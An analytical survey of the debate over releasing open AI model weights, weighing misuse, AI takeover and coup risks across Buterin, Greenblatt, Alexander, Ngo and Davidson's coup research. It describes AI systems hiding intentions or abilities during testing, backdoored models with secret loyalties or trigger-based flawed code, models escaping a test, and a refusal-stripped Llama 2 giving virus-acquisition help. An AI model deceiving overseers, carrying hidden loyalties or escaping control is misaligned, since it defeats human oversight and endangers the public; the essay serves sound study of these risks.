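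In the 2023 essay, Buterin wrote that society should discourage technologies that favour attackers, which seems to count against publication. A general-purpose model is hard to classify in this way because it also helps vaccine researchers. He admits that a technology can play different roles over different periods, and this model might favour attackers for ten years and be fairly harmless afterwards. His principles would probably lead him to wish that nobody had trained it, but neither essay contains a rule for whether a developer should publish or keep a model that already exists.

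In the invented example, the break-even ratio is 5 before the defences arrive and 1 afterwards. Someone who thinks entrenchment is twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe should want the developer to wait, while someone who thinks it is six times as bad should want publication now. Severity therefore matters during the delay just as it did before anyone proposed d/acc. A supporter who thinks entrenchment is only twice as bad could still favour immediate release, but only if they assumed different facts, for example that the developer might become too powerful to remove within ten years, or that governments might ignore the danger until the model is public.

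A soft pause would help only partly. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, so a shutdown of industrial chips would stop many people from running it. The shutdown wouldn't affect smaller models on home computers, and the published weights would still be there when the chips came back on. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because he expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today.

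Funding problems could make the delay longer. Open defences are hard to sell, because anyone can copy an open vaccine design and everyone benefits from cleaner air. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central control undermines many ordinary business models, and that the leading vaccine projects are proprietary. Balvi, a fund that pays for open-source work against airborne disease, started with an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021. Buterin has also helped develop ways for communities to fund public goods, but he says critics found that one of them quickly became a popularity contest, in which visible applications did better than obscure but essential software. Defences that few people notice, such as an air filter in a school basement, could lose out on funding in the same way.

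Some dangers may leave no time to catch up. In 2023 Buterin observed that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, as happened with air pollution and the ozone layer. He stressed that people had to work for these successes. But they also had decades to do it, and a superintelligence that escaped control might not allow a second attempt. *reply to vitalik on d acc* adds that a small lead in intelligence could create a very large offensive advantage, so the balance between attackers and defenders might not survive rapid AI progress.

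Buterin accepts much of this. He expects that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence and that people using ordinary tools won't be able to compete with it. His long-term answer is to bring humans and machines closer together, starting with AI tools that need constant human direction and moving on to brain-computer interfaces. This might keep people in control, but it is even more speculative than universal air filtering and unlikely to be ready before developers have to decide whether to release the weights of the next few generations of models.

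### The debate with Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the hardware company Extropic, attacks d/acc from the e/acc side. Under the name Beff Jezos, he became the best-known advocate of e/acc. He debated Buterin on a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which later signed the July letter. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) gives the original date as 25 March, and the firm released the debate again on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

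a16z crypto sums up e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward and should go faster, and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully or risk losing control. One of the main questions was whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. Someone who thinks steering is impossible could agree with Buterin about how bad dictatorship and extinction would be and still reject every one of his proposals.

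According to Coinlive, Buterin said that he didn't oppose artificial general intelligence, but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile and a 400-year delay would not. In 2023 he had called the cost of even a decade's delay "incredibly high", so he must think that four extra years would considerably improve safety. He also questioned whether humanity could choose the eight-year path.

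People who call themselves d/acc don't all share this caution. Buterin complains that some describe their focus as "OFFENSE" and that many supporters of decentralized AI pay too little attention to defence. He describes d/acc as a kind of libertarianism that will accept government intervention now "to prevent much worse un-freedom tomorrow". The research ban he suggested in 2023 and his proposed soft pause would both restrict AI developers far more than anything Amodei asked for in July 2026.

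## Safety researchers who weigh misuse deaths against AI takeover

Many AI safety researchers share Buterin's fear that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about open weights. Nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous, and some of these researchers want developers to withhold their most capable models. Others expect people to die as a result of releasing those models but think it could still be worthwhile, because open models may help researchers prevent an AI takeover.

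### The case for withholding dangerous models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a few months after Meta published Llama 2. They accepted that open release had done much more good than harm for software and for most AI so far. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish, but they expected that some models soon would be.

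In their main argument, Seger and colleagues expected the attack-defence balance to favour attackers more for capable AI models than for ordinary software. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders, because many people can look for bugs and a fix is usually easy to install. With an open model, an attacker can strip out the safeguards, train the model in new dangerous skills and study it for weaknesses. Researchers need far more time and money to find a flaw in a model than in a program, and often have no simple way to repair it. Even if they do repair it, people running older copies may never install the fix, and attackers have good reason not to.

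Seger and colleagues note that the major laboratories are unelected and mostly serve their shareholders, and they see good reasons to spread influence over AI more widely. But they doubt that publishing weights would spread it very far. Publication gives outsiders the most influence over how people adapt and apply models, although few outsiders can afford to work at the frontier. The original developer can also copy outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire the people who made them. Publication adds least to the public's influence over how companies and governments use and regulate AI. To increase that influence, the paper suggests citizens' assemblies, oversight boards chosen partly by lot, regulation by democratic governments, and a "golden share" that would let a public-interest trust outvote the other shareholders.

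In the break-even calculation's terms, these researchers think Δc is small and that society can reduce concentrated power in other ways. Someone could accept this and still consider dictatorship worse than a pandemic. The weak point is that most of these alternatives need the cooperation of the people whose power they would limit. A company cannot take back weights it has published, but it can ignore a citizens' assembly or lobby against a regulation.

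More recent proposals for restriction also leave room for open models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) acknowledges that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, but calls it "irresponsible" to publish models that can create weapons of mass destruction, such as one with an expert's knowledge of virology. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep frontier systems closed and let developers publish less capable ones. It lists reduced dependence on a few providers as a benefit of open weights, and relies on the less capable models to preserve that benefit. Those models would protect a hospital from lock-in, because a hospital rarely needs the strongest model. They would do much less to prevent entrenched rule, since a government or company trying to seize power would probably use a frontier model that its opponents didn't have.

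Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Amodei's ranking of threats, thinks that releasing a model's weights could lead to tyranny. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written just after the July 2026 industry letter, he argues that once anyone can run a sufficiently advanced model without safeguards, whoever remains in control will have to watch everyone else. He expects "some portion of a panopticon" at best and an authoritarian dystopia at worst, and concludes that withholding the model would have left people much freer. If he is right, Δc is negative, and people who fear dictatorship should oppose release even if they don't care about terrorism.

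*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, describes a similar dilemma but is much more sympathetic to open models. It argues that the only defence anyone has proposed against their dangers is something like global surveillance, which no country could build in time and which might be undesirable anyway. The author values open models as one of the few checks on powerful institutions, and so does not support regulating them yet. The post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who expected open models to matter little because an "army of superintelligences" would probably find any terrorists using them. Kokotajlo therefore worries less about misuse only because he expects somebody to have extraordinary powers of surveillance.

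Buterin's air filters and virus tests are meant to avoid this choice. Mowshowitz doubts that such defences will work against sufficiently advanced AI, because people can only prepare for the attacks they think of.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or similar weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025) that if developers published the weights of models with that ability, the releases would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation but would probably still do more good than harm.

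An expected toll of 100,000 is an average over possible outcomes. In most years no attack would succeed, but there would be a small chance of one that killed millions. Greenblatt compares this with a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed models have good safeguards. If closed models also helped terrorists, publishing weights would add fewer deaths.

He bases the figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year on Covid, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 0.001 × 30 million, or 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest must come from the increase being larger than 0.1% and from worse possibilities. An engineered virus could be far deadlier than Covid, and one famous attack might inspire others, as has happened with mass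 shootings in the United States.

Greenblatt doesn't make the following conversions, but they give an idea of the scale:

| 100,000 expected deaths a year is equal to | Calculation |
|---|---|
| A 0.33% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people | 100,000 ÷ 30 million |
| 0.00125% of the world's population each year | 100,000 ÷ 8 billion |

By this measure alone, Greenblatt would oppose release. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that open release would offset this cost, because it would have to raise world economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models in closed form.

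The risk of AI takeover changes his conclusion. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open models could reduce this risk by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies, who could retrain a model however they liked, remove its refusals and examine its internal workings. People would also see for themselves what AI can do, which might make them take the danger more seriously.

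Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, or 16,000 times the yearly toll from misuse. Open models would offset the deaths from each year of extra misuse if they lowered expected fatalities by 0.00125 percentage points, from 20% to 19.99875%. Offsetting ten years of misuse would require a reduction of 0.0125 points. The required reduction is even smaller for people who, like Greenblatt, also count the loss of human influence over the future.

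Nobody can measure an effect this small, and it could easily go the other way. If open models instead raised expected fatalities by 0.00125 points, they would double the first year's toll. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could help outside researchers make AI more powerful, which he considers probably bad. He also suggests, more tentatively, that they might slow progress by reducing the largest companies' profits and therefore their investment. He thinks open models reduce the risk of takeover overall but says he does not fully justify this, because it depends on difficult estimates of the value of the extra research and public awareness.

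His conclusion therefore depends much more on whether open models raise or lower the risk of takeover than on how many people die from misuse. Even if misuse killed a million people a year, the break-even reduction in takeover risk would still be only 0.0125 percentage points for each year of misuse. Critics would be more likely to change his mind by disputing how open models affect takeover risk than by arguing about bioterrorism.

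One commenter on the post suggested that a pandemic would make governments and the public worse at making decisions, perhaps at a critical time for AI. If so, misuse would itself make takeover more likely, and the two harms could not simply be weighed against each other. Another commenter worried that a model might hide its abilities during testing, so that its developer would publish it and it would then spread by copying itself.

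Concentrated power is a minor term in Greenblatt's calculation. He briefly mentions that greater public awareness would also help prevent a coup by people using AI, but he doesn't estimate the effect. In the three-harm formula, he believes that Δt is negative and that S_t is large enough for the reduction in takeover risk to outweigh the added misuse. Release is then better on balance even if it has no effect on dictatorship. His position shows that he considers takeover far worse than a pandemic, but it gives little indication of how he would rank a pandemic against a dictatorship.

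### Why Greenblatt would not campaign for or against release

Greenblatt thinks release would probably do more good than harm, but he does not recommend it. He describes it as "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He would see a company that published such a model as acting aggressively on everyone else's behalf, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He also thinks advocates can achieve more by working on other things.

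He does not want people who mainly fear takeover to campaign against release either, for example by lobbying, writing opinion articles or organising employees at AI laboratories. Open models are popular with many influential groups, so a campaign would make enemies while trying to stop something that probably helps the campaigners' own cause. Some people want to oppose early releases to set a precedent for more dangerous ones, but he isn't persuaded that such a doubtful gain would justify a large political fight. He has some sympathy for people who simply say they find the releases unacceptable.

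He does want campaigners to hold companies to their promises. If a company has committed to withholding models above some level of danger, he thinks people should penalize it for breaking that commitment or misleading the public about its tests. He would also press developers of open models to remove virology from their training data, which might cut the risk to a half or a third. He would press them to support better screening of DNA orders too, which he thinks could eliminate most of the danger from models at this level if done well.

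This makes it hard to infer his ranking from what he does. Taken alone, his refusal to oppose open models could suggest that he doesn't mind the deaths, while his refusal to support them could suggest that he puts misuse first. Both refusals depend partly on political tactics and, by his account, partly on how misuse compares with takeover.

### When the balance changes

Greenblatt's conclusion applies to models that help amateurs make known weapons. He expects open release to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. He expects the same once models are capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning they can copy themselves, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Publishing either kind of model could make takeover more likely, so Δt would become positive. Misuse and takeover would then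 both count against release, and its supporters would need another reason, such as a strong fear of dictatorship.

He is somewhat less sure about models that help experts invent new biological weapons, but he thinks releasing them would probably be bad too. He would also oppose releasing a model if outsiders could use it to learn important secrets about building better AI. He could become more supportive of release if researchers largely solved AI misalignment, though he would still worry about models that could automate developing extremely lethal weapons.

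In 2025 he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models with these more advanced abilities, so he saw little need to campaign against it. He admitted he might be wrong, since a company can profit by giving away a product that makes its other products more valuable. The July 2026 industry letter makes his guess seem less likely to be right, although it did not commit anyone to publishing such models.

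### Do safety researchers use the largest open models?

The most practical objection to Greenblatt came from a commenter on his post, who had looked for safety research that used DeepSeek's large open models, V3 and R1, and found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold large ones without losing much safety research. Small models would become useful to bioterrorists later than large ones, and companies could remove biology from the small models' training data with less loss to customers, who mostly want them for mathematics and programming.

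Someone replied that researchers also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to somewhat larger ones, and that models of that size could come close to the frontier. The same person conceded a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter for safety research. Even the 70-billion-parameter model is only a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3, so the research done in 2025 is weak support for publishing a model as large as K3.

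Seger and colleagues had raised similar doubts in 2023, because many researchers outside the companies could not afford to run the largest models, and techniques for studying a model's internal workings were not yet ready for models that large. However, some abilities appear only in the largest models, so researchers can't study them in small ones. The commenter also expected large open models to become more useful to safety researchers as the tools for working with them improved.

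Publishing only small models may not stay safe for long. After testing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers warned in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that even small open models could reach the company's threshold for high risk if progress continued at a similar pace.

Companies could also let safety researchers examine a closed model's internal workings without releasing its weights. Mowshowitz thinks this can be a better trade-off, although the weights might still leak, as they did when Meta sent download links for its first Llama model to many people. Greenblatt agrees that better access would make open weights much less valuable for safety. But it would do less for public awareness, because only the chosen researchers would see what the model could do. It would also let companies choose who studied their models, which is why Seger and colleagues suggested that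 an independent body might decide.

### Alexander's argument from warning time

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI takeover, is also neutral about open weights, but he gets there without estimating deaths. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he asks how much warning each danger would give.

He argues that the public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demands drastic action once a smaller one has happened. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Safety advocates have limited political influence, so he thinks they should use it only on dangers for which the first "foreshock" would come too late.

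Takeover meets that condition because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, much as Japan hid its plans before attacking Pearl Harbor, and researchers might need years to learn how to align it. Criminal hacking does not, because Alexander expects that, unless defenders can cope, hackers with open models may do billions of dollars of damage and governments will then panic and ban open weights. He finds bioterrorism more frightening, but notes that the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack would kill perhaps two people instead of one and lead to a ban.

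Alexander's argument ranks the harms by how urgently advocates need to act rather than by how bad they are. Someone who thought an engineered pandemic was worse than an AI takeover could accept it and still spend all their time on takeover. Alexander thinks open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and that the other ways of staying free are fewer and harder. But he doesn't apply his test of how much warning a harm gives to concentrated power. Customers would notice higher prices long before a company controlled their lives, but a group seizing a state would have good reason to hide its plans. The more severe forms of centralization might therefore give as little warning as an AI takeover.

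Alexander also thinks open models add little to the danger of takeover for now, because nobody knows how to align any advanced AI, open or closed. If the laboratories learn how to align their own models, he expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give people time to prepare for a dangerous open model. A July analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. This fits Alexander's figure, but the gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the warning period may be getting shorter.

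Takeover might also give more warning than Alexander allows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible early signs, including a small disaster, an AI that slowly gathers resources, and one that tries to do something misaligned but fails. One of Alexander's examples, the Hugging Face break-in, looks more like an early sign of losing control of AI than of criminals misusing open weights, because the models involved were closed and had escaped from a test. Even if a superintelligence would not make such revealing mistakes, weaker systems may make them first.

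### If the first attack is a catastrophe

Alexander himself raises the strongest objection to his argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI may go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand without anyone attempting an attack in between. The first AI-assisted attack could then kill millions.

How likely this is depends on how often people attempt attacks. Suppose attempts come at random, on average once every five years, and AI takes one year to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that nobody attempts an attack during that year is then 82%. With an average of two attempts a year, it falls to 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on whether Alexander is right to reply that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier.

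The median of zero deaths also does not rule out a high average. If 999 attacks killed nobody and one killed 30 million people, the median would be zero and the average would be 30,000. Greenblatt's estimate depends almost entirely on such rare disasters. Alexander points out that most classic weapons, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale up well, but a contagious virus does not need to be produced in large quantities. The first successful release could cause a pandemic without any smaller attack before it.

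Attackers also take time to prepare. A group that downloaded a model in 2026 might not attack until 2028, and by then developers could have published several stronger models, which a ban could not recall. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* similarly argues that acting only after misuse is observed may be too late if a model greatly helps attackers and its safeguards don't survive modification. In that case, its author would consider stricter limits before release, but not the permanent closure of all frontier models.

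Alexander also replies that hacking alone will alarm governments before bioterrorism becomes a serious danger. Models are starting to gain the hacking abilities he has in mind. In a test by the US standards agency NIST (2026), Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. NIST concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if directed to and given initial access, although the simulation had no active defenders.

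Events after the first real attacks only partly support Alexander's theory. Mowshowitz reports that two members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face break-in and other failures by proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut down their models but would not cover open weights. He also expects misuse to cause smaller disasters before people lose control of AI, but he reads the public's reaction to the break-in as a sign that governments will not act seriously until many people have been hurt. The United States still had not imposed a broad ban on open models after the breaches at South Korean banks that autumn. Those breaches are a limited test of the theory because they happened in another country and did far less damage than Alexander expects before a ban.

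Some researchers doubt that even a serious warning would slow the race between companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally. Learning that the disaster would be worse gives neither a reason to slow down, because it makes leading and following worse by the same amount. Only a change in the rules, such as making companies liable for the damage, would alter their incentives. Alexander expects such a change, with governments banning open weights rather than companies holding back. But he also says China produces the best open models, and an American ban would not stop Chinese developers from publishing more.

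### Hostile states

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a Twitter thread of 31 July 2024 that terrorists may not be the most dangerous people to download a model. The thread appears under his name on LessWrong's *Open Source AI* page. Ngo did not dismiss bioterrorism, but he thought people could easily become disproportionately afraid of it. He was more concerned that a country such as North Korea might become able to kill billions of people. A commenter on Greenblatt's post similarly worried that North Korea, which probably could not build a frontier model from scratch, might be able to retrain one that someone else had published.

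A state has more money, laboratories and patience than a terrorist group, so a model could help it build much more dangerous weapons. A government may also be easier to deter, because it has territory and a regime to lose. State misuse matters for Alexander's argument because a state would have no reason to carry out a small attack first. It could develop a weapon in secret and keep it in reserve, leaving other countries with no warning to react to.

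Ngo thought open models had been very valuable for alignment research, and he did not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. He wanted open models to stay a year or two behind the frontier so that the world could prepare for the largest risks, and he believed in 2024 that they already were. If they caught up, he favoured a mandatory delay before publication so that defenders could start using the new model first. The UK institute's estimate of the gap in cyber abilities is well below the one he wanted.

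He also doubted that misaligned open models would gain much power by spreading across the internet. He worried more about AI systems taking power from inside influential institutions, which can use closed models as easily as open ones. Withholding weights might therefore do little to prevent the kind of takeover he feared most, even if it kept a dangerous model away from North Korea.

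## Researchers of AI-enabled coups: high concern about power, little reliance on open weights

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar also expect trouble from inside powerful institutions, but they focus on the people in charge. Their April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They fear concentrated power as much as almost anyone in the open-weight debate does. Yet they barely discuss open weights, and instead want legislators, auditors and rival companies to share access to the strongest models.

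### How a small group could seize a state

Coups have always needed accomplices. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson explains that military plotters mainly have to convince soldiers that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they seize radio stations. Few soldiers want to be on the losing side, so a tenth of an army can win if the rest does nothing. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the 20th century, mostly outside mature democracies. Soldiers in mature democracies tend to be loyal to the constitution and expect the same of each other.

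The report describes three ways AI could remove this protection. All of them assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. An army facing a crisis might rush to buy robot soldiers and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots might then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

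AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Once AI does most of a company's research, the chief executive could order the AI systems doing the research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next until one helped to build military systems. Anthropic demonstrated a crude version of hidden behaviour in a model that wrote secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and inserted flaws when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson thought that testers would probably catch a secret loyalty in early 2025 models, but that much more capable systems could hide one as well as a human spy does.

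The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Davidson imagines a company with enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level AI. An executive who secretly diverted 1% of that capacity would have the equivalent of at least a million capable people planning how to take power. Forethought argues that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because others could keep the group in check.

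### Where Davidson ranks coups

AXRP's introduction to the interview suggests that coups could be "comparably important" to the risk from misaligned AI. Davidson ranks them "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance, above terrorists' use of AI for biological or cyber attacks. He thinks extra work on coups would be more valuable than extra work on takeover, because so few people study coups.

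The interviewer, Daniel Filan, then asked whether coups were worse than terrorism or just more likely. Davidson said he hadn't thought about the comparison in depth, but he gave reasons to believe both. A coup leader could plausibly keep power for a very long time, whereas it is hard to kill everyone with a biological weapon. Many people also want power, and some of them will control advanced AI, but very few want everyone dead. He therefore seems to consider a typical coup worse than a typical AI-assisted attack, though his ranking also depends on likelihood.

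He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up", and gave a similar figure for AI takeover. If the two are about equally likely, his placing takeover first suggests that he considers it somewhat worse. This is weak evidence, since the 10% covers only the United States.

In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter supposed that rule by a few humans would be a tenth as bad as AI takeover. On that assumption, a coup that prevented takeover by ending the race to build AI might be good news, because losing 10% of the future's value for certain would be better than, say, a 20% chance of losing nearly all of it.

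Others doubted that a coup would prevent AI takeover, because plotters would have to trust AI with military force and teach it to deceive auditors, which would help a misaligned system take over. The participants also pointed out that audits and better security protect against both dangers. But one accepted that merging all AI development into one project might make takeover less likely and a coup more likely. Anyone deciding on such a project would have to compare how bad the two outcomes are.

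### Access for several groups

*AI-Enabled Coups* aims to stop any person or group from gaining an overwhelming advantage. It recommends training AI systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and giving independent auditors access to models' internal workings and training data. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several providers, and that no one person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup.

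The main text of the report does not mention open weights. The closest it comes is a passage on sharing access, which accepts that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. It then rules this out for dangerous capabilities, such as military research, while saying that most others can be public with negligible risk. The authors would divide access as follows:

| Capability | Who should have access |
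|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then more widely |
| AI research | Employees and auditors |
| Political and strategic advice | The public where possible, otherwise many independent groups, including all political parties |

A company that hosts a model can let it give strategic advice while blocking most requests for help with hacking. Publishing the weights removes that control, because anyone who downloads the model gets both abilities and can train away its refusals. Someone could therefore agree with the report that everyone should have an AI strategist and still oppose publishing the weights of a model that is also highly skilled at hacking.

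Davidson mentions open source once in the AXRP interview, while comparing coups with bioterrorism. He says that past a certain point "it might be necessary to prevent open source", but also that it might never be. He thinks this depends on how far ahead closed models are, how quickly defences arrive and what else an attacker needs. He treats open source here as a misuse risk and doesn't suggest it as a protection against coups.

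### What open weights would add

Open weights would do little about an army of loyal robots because, as Davidson points out, the government controls the machines and nobody else could install their own AI in them. A rival company could help more. If two companies trained their systems separately, each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties, and one company's AI could control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. Davidson thinks two independent companies would provide much of the protection that comes from competition.

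Open weights would be more useful against secret loyalties. A plotter has to worry that someone will keep a copy of the model and use better tests to expose its loyalty years later. Davidson suggests that companies could deposit their weights in a secure facility to allow such testing, and that chips could check whether the model in use matches the deposited copy. Publishing the weights would let far more people look for a hidden loyalty. But companies and armies are unlikely to publish the internal and military models that a plotter would most want to corrupt.

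The best argument for open weights is that they counter exclusive access, since opponents of a coup could run a strong model without anyone's permission. But they would get it after a delay, and AI could advance a long way in the meantime. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. At that speed, open models' recent lag of four to seven months in cyber abilities could leave the public with a far weaker model, even if every developer eventually published its weights. People would also need enough chips to run it.

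The value of release depends on what it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a coup is 5% if one group has exclusive access, 1.5% if several vetted groups share access and 1% if the weights are public. Suppose also that publication raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 1 percentage point compared with either closed arrangement. Publication lowers the chance of a coup by 4 points compared with exclusive access, so it is the better choice if a coup is more than a quarter as bad as a misuse catastrophe. Compared with shared access, it lowers the chance by only half a point, so a coup would have to be more than twice as bad. Someone who thinks the two harms are equally bad would rank shared access first, publication second and exclusive access last.

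A serious weakness of shared access is that a leader could capture the groups that share it. Davidson describes how elected leaders, as in Venezuela, dismantle democracies by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists, and these are some of the institutions that are supposed to hold the leader in check. A company or government could also cut off these groups' access, as the US government in effect did to all of Anthropic's customers for two models in June 2026. Nobody can recall published weights, which makes them dangerous in the hands of terrorists but would also make them more dependable for a persecuted opposition.

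The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but argues that one person could not remove all of them and that leaders may not consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. This argument is more convincing for a country whose institutions still work than for one where a leader has already captured them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

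Anthropic had to decide who should get access to a dangerous capability when it developed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release and at first limited it to staff and a few outside customers. Through Project Glasswing, it then gave access for defensive work to organisations that run important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase.

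Anthropic wanted to limit harm from cyberattacks. It argued that securing the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to have time to find and repair flaws first. The coup report had recommended a similar approach to hacking abilities a year earlier.

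Some writers nevertheless saw a coup risk. In one of the report's scenarios, plotters with far better hacking abilities than anyone else seize or disable an army's autonomous weapons. Few armies depend on such weapons yet, but a model like Mythos could already let a smaller group disrupt essential systems during a political crisis. The writers also worried that a private company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could protect themselves. Governments without access might depend on an American company for their security, and plotters would have good reason to pressure or infiltrate that company. But the writers thought Anthropic was behaving responsibly and that fixing flaws would make some coups harder.

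Publishing the weights would have ended this exclusive access, but criminals and plotters would have received the model on the same day as the people trying to repair the flaws. Glasswing avoided that problem but did less about the concentration of power. Apple and JPMorgan Chase have good reason to fix their own software, but it isn't their job to check whether Anthropic or the president is becoming too powerful. The British tests gave one public body some knowledge of the model. The report recommends going further, with legislators and independent auditors monitoring how people use such a model, including people inside the company.

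Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, has warned that a developer widens the gap in power between itself and the public if it withholds a model but keeps using it. The public would have less warning of what was coming and less time to adapt. Some laboratories were discussing such a policy in November 2026.

The coup report proposes limiting this danger by requiring companies to disclose what their internal models can do and who is using large amounts of computing power. If public disclosure would be dangerous, the information would go only to several trusted groups. Outside testers would examine models before staff began using them. Disclosure would help outsiders notice a growing gap, but to do much about it they would still need access to a strong model or the power to stop its use.

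### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that workers have influence because companies and governments need their labour. If AI did all valuable work, governments could live on revenue from the AI industry and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted, as in some oil-rich dictatorships. Rich people could pay for more copies of an AI and use their labour to become richer and more powerful.

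Elections might continue in such a world. Hadshar imagines political parties using biased AI systems from large technology companies to choose their candidates, who would compete by promising more generous state payments. Voters might be content with their rising incomes while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and influenced what people believed.

Hadshar gives several reasons why people might not unite to prevent such a concentration of power, even though almost everyone would lose influence, including many of today's elite. Change may come too quickly, people may not notice it or may have more urgent worries, and rising wealth could buy off many of those able to resist. Her forecast depends on AI becoming much more capable. If progress stopped at the level of late 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration, of a kind that has happened before.

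This kind of change can happen without secret loyalties, so auditing for them wouldn't prevent it. Hadshar prefers measures that help people understand what is happening, such as public fact-checking and forecasting tools. She also wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have access to frontier AI, and she wants computing power to be more widely distributed.

Open weights could help with some of this. A newspaper could use an open model to investigate an AI company without relying on that company's product. But an open model would not give workers back their lost bargaining power, and employers could use the same free model to replace them sooner.

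## Factual beliefs that can pass for a severity ranking

Davidson and his co-authors fear concentrated power but barely mention open weights, so someone who knew only their policy might think they cared less about dictatorship than Nvidia does. It is easy to misread anyone in this dispute the same way, because people who agree about how bad each harm would be can still favor opposite policies. They may disagree about whether models help amateurs with biology, whether attackers or defenders gain more, how far open models trail closed ones, and who can run them. Researchers have measured some of these factors since 2025.

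### Do models help novices with biology?

In 2023 a team that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt held a hackathon in which participants asked Meta's open model Llama 2 how to obtain a pandemic virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version without the refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information. Critics objected that nobody had tried the task with a search engine alone. Without that comparison, the hackathon couldn't show whether the model told people anything they wouldn't have found anyway. A later study by the research institute RAND, published in January 2024, included an internet-only group and found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model.

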